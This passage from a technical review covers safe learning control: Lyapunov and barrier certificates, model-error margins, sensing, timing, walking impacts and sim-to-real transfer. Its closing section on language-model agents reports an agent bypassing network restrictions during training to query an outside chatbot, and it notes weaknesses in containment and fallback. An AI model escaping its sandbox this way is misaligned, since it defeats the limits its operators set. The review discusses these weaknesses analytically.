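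Wei and colleagues train the Lyapunov function and the controller together, assuming the worst disturbance the error bound allows, and then verify the result. They state that the guarantee is exactly as strong as that bound, and that finding the bound is a separate problem. According to *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026), data-driven methods for robust certificates still assume a known approximate model and a bound on its error.

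An engineer can estimate the bound statistically. In *conformal prediction*, for example, the engineer runs 99 trials under one controller, records the largest model error in each, and takes the 90th smallest of these values. In another trial under the same controller, the error stays below that value with at least 90 percent probability. But adding the value to the controller as a margin changes which states the controller visits and which commands it gives, and the model's error may be larger there.

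Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues construct an example in which this goes badly wrong. The model predicts dx/dt = u, but the real system follows dx/dt = −(1 + x)u, so the model has the sign of the command's effect wrong. The state x must not fall below zero. In the calibration trials the controller always commands −0.3, which drives x up, so every trial is safe. The errors in these trials give a margin of about 1.34. A barrier-function filter with that margin commands at least 0.84, because the model predicts that a positive command moves x away from the limit. The command actually pushes x down, and every trial leaves the safe set within 1.2 seconds. A larger margin would make the filter command a larger positive value and push x down faster.

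Their remedy updates the margin in rounds. Each new margin includes an allowance for how much changing the controller could increase the model error. The allowance depends on a constant that grows exponentially with the length of a trial, so it can be very cautious for long trials. The remedy also requires limits on how sharply the real system can change. The controller in the first round need not be safe. A learner that updates its policy after every trial faces the same problem, since each update changes where the system goes and the model errors it encounters there.

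### The controller knows the state

A controller calculates L from its sensor readings. On Perkins and Barto's arm, the base law commands an acceleration of −θ − 1.418ω for each joint. If a sensor reads one joint's velocity 0.1 too high, that joint comes to rest 8 degrees from its goal, where the two terms cancel. The controller then calculates L as about 0.014, well below the wrapper's threshold of 0.1, so the wrapper replaces each of the learner's commands with the base law's. The joint stays outside the goal region until time runs out.

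Engineers can treat bounded measurement errors as a disturbance. In the system above, the law u = −0.7x brings the state to within 0.14 of zero when readings are off by at most 0.1. Schoellig and colleagues describe the general property, *input-to-state stability*, in which the effect of the starting state dies out over time and the size of the disturbances limits the remaining deviation.

A margin does not help if the sensors miss a necessary quantity altogether. Suppose the pendulum has a sensor for its angle but none for its velocity. The rod passes the bottom at the same angle in both directions, but the same torque adds energy on one pass and removes it on the other. Any torque that depends only on the angle acts like a spring. It removes on the return swing the energy it added on the way out, so the rod would gain no energy over a full swing.

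The usual solution is to use past readings. Two angles measured in quick succession give an estimate of the velocity, which the energy laws can use. The guarantee then has to cover the estimate as well as the controller. The earlier example from Barbara and colleagues shows that stability can fail when a controller has to estimate the state of a nonlinear system. In practice, according to Schoellig and colleagues, designers often give a policy all the available measurements, sometimes including past ones, without knowing whether these make up the full state.

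In *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) write that the main obstacle to scaling up these methods is handling systems with many variables or incomplete measurements.

### Descent holds while an action runs

Perkins and Barto's theorems compare L at one decision with L at the next. Each choice the learner makes runs for a whole second, and the theorems alone place no limit on L during that time. Perkins and Barto's energy laws do limit it, because they are feedback laws that react to the rod throughout the second and always push in the direction of motion, so the energy never decreases.

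A barrier function gives less protection when the motor holds each command for a second. The one that caps the pendulum's energy at 2.5 requires ωu ≤ 2.5 − E. A rod that passes the top with an energy of 2.4 has a speed of 0.894, so the condition allows a torque of 0.112. If the motor holds that torque for a second, the rod speeds up as it falls and turns through about 1.1 radians. The motor adds 0.12 units of energy, which takes the total to 2.52, above the cap, even though the command met the condition when the learner chose it.

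A law that recomputes the torque as the rod speeds up would keep the energy below 2.5. Real controllers also work in steps, and even though these are much shorter, they leave small errors. Perkins and Barto simulated the pendulum in steps of 0.01 seconds, and the energy usually overshot 2 by about 0.0001. A rod with that much extra energy passes the top at a speed of 0.014, too fast for a goal region that extends only 0.01, so Perkins and Barto added a corrective torque that removed the excess.

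An engineer can also leave a margin for the time between checks or have the learner choose actions more often. In pilot runs on the jolted pendulum, Perkins and Barto found that the learner had to choose more than once a second to perform well, and they settled on a choice every 0.3 seconds.

### The task has a target

Perkins and Barto say that their approach applies mainly to tasks in which the system has to reach a region, stay in it or follow a path. They distinguish several guarantees a designer might want: that the system will remain in a set, reach it, reach it and remain there, keep returning to it, or approach it ever more closely. The guarantee of remaining in a set can still apply to a task without a target.

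A walking robot's intended gait can serve as a target, with L measuring the distance from it. But each time a foot hits the ground, the robot's velocities change abruptly and L may jump. Suppose the controller halves L between footfalls. If each impact multiplies L by 1.5, L falls by a quarter per step and the robot settles into its gait, even though L rises at every impact. If impacts on rough ground multiply L by 2.5, L grows by a quarter per step. The designer therefore has to prove that L falls over each whole step, which requires a limit on how much an impact can raise L.

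The proofs for Lyapunov rewards on humanoid robots, described earlier, do not account for impacts. Schoellig and colleagues list systems that combine continuous motion with sudden changes as one area into which the field still has to expand.

Some methods keep only the safety part of the guarantee. Perkins and Barto describe work by Huber and Grupen in the late 1990s in which a robot learned which low-level controllers to activate. The designers had already removed actions that broke basic safety constraints, but nothing ensured that the robot would succeed at the task.

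A robot that helps around a house has no single state to settle in, and what counts as harm depends on the situation. For example, carrying a full cup across a room is fine unless the route passes over an open laptop. Schoellig and colleagues report that researchers are beginning to extend safety certificates from geometric limits, such as avoiding collisions, to common-sense rules like this one. Someone still has to translate each rule into a set of states the robot can recognise.

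### The learning has to happen on the machine

A better model of the system gives the designer a stronger guarantee but less reason to have the controller learn on the machine. Perkins and Barto concede this, but they see a use for learning on the machine when the designer does not know in advance exactly which system the learner will face.

*Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) states that nearly all modern research on locomotion trains policies in simulation before transferring them to hardware. Learning a stable gait typically takes tens of millions of interactions, which on a real robot would mean months of continuous operation, with wear, falls and constant supervision. Simulators run many copies of the robot at once, faster than real time, and can shorten training to minutes, as the title of *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15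 Minutes* (2025) suggests.

The simulator still differs from the machine. The usual remedy is *domain randomisation*, which trains one policy on many simulated versions of the robot with, for instance, different masses and friction. The resulting policy is a compromise between these versions. If the growth factor in the earlier system lies between 0.7 and 1.7, the natural compromise is the law u = −1.2x. On a machine whose factor is 1.5, that law leaves 30 percent of each deviation after one step, while u = −1.5x would leave none. Schoellig and colleagues note that it is hard to determine in advance how much performance a designer gives up for this robustness.

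In that example, the designer knows enough to keep the machine stable but not enough to choose the best law. Every k between 0.7 and 1.7 stabilises every system in the range, so a learner can safely try them on the real machine to find the best one. The case for a descent constraint is strongest in situations like this, which arise when a machine wears out, picks up an unknown load or touches materials that the simulator represents poorly.

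A robot can do part of its learning before it runs on hardware. *SHOES* (2026) adapts skills that legged robots learned in simulation to the real hardware. A learner that adjusts only a few parameters needs little data. In a worked example by Schoellig and colleagues, an algorithm tuned one number in a controller that balances a pole. It used each trial to predict which value to try next, and came close to the best value after five iterations, each with 30 seconds of data. An engineer who tunes a controller this way on a real pole needs to know which values keep the pole upright.

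### Language-model agents

Language-model agents, which act by writing text and using software tools, fall outside this theory. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent had got past network restrictions during a training run and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. There is no known description of the state of such an agent and the systems it can affect, no target region for it to settle in, and no function that falls as it gets closer. A designer therefore cannot check its actions for descent or calculate a margin for model error. Containment carries over in a weaker form. Like Perkins and Barto's theorems, limits on which systems an agent can reach need no assumptions about how the learner chooses. But a designer can prove that the pendulum's energy stays below its cap,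 while network restrictions work only if the people who set them up have closed every way out. A trusted fallback also carries over, since operators can stop an agent or hand its task to a person or a simpler program. However, they have no test for recoverable states, so they cannot calculate the last moment when stepping in would prevent harm, and stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done on someone else's system.
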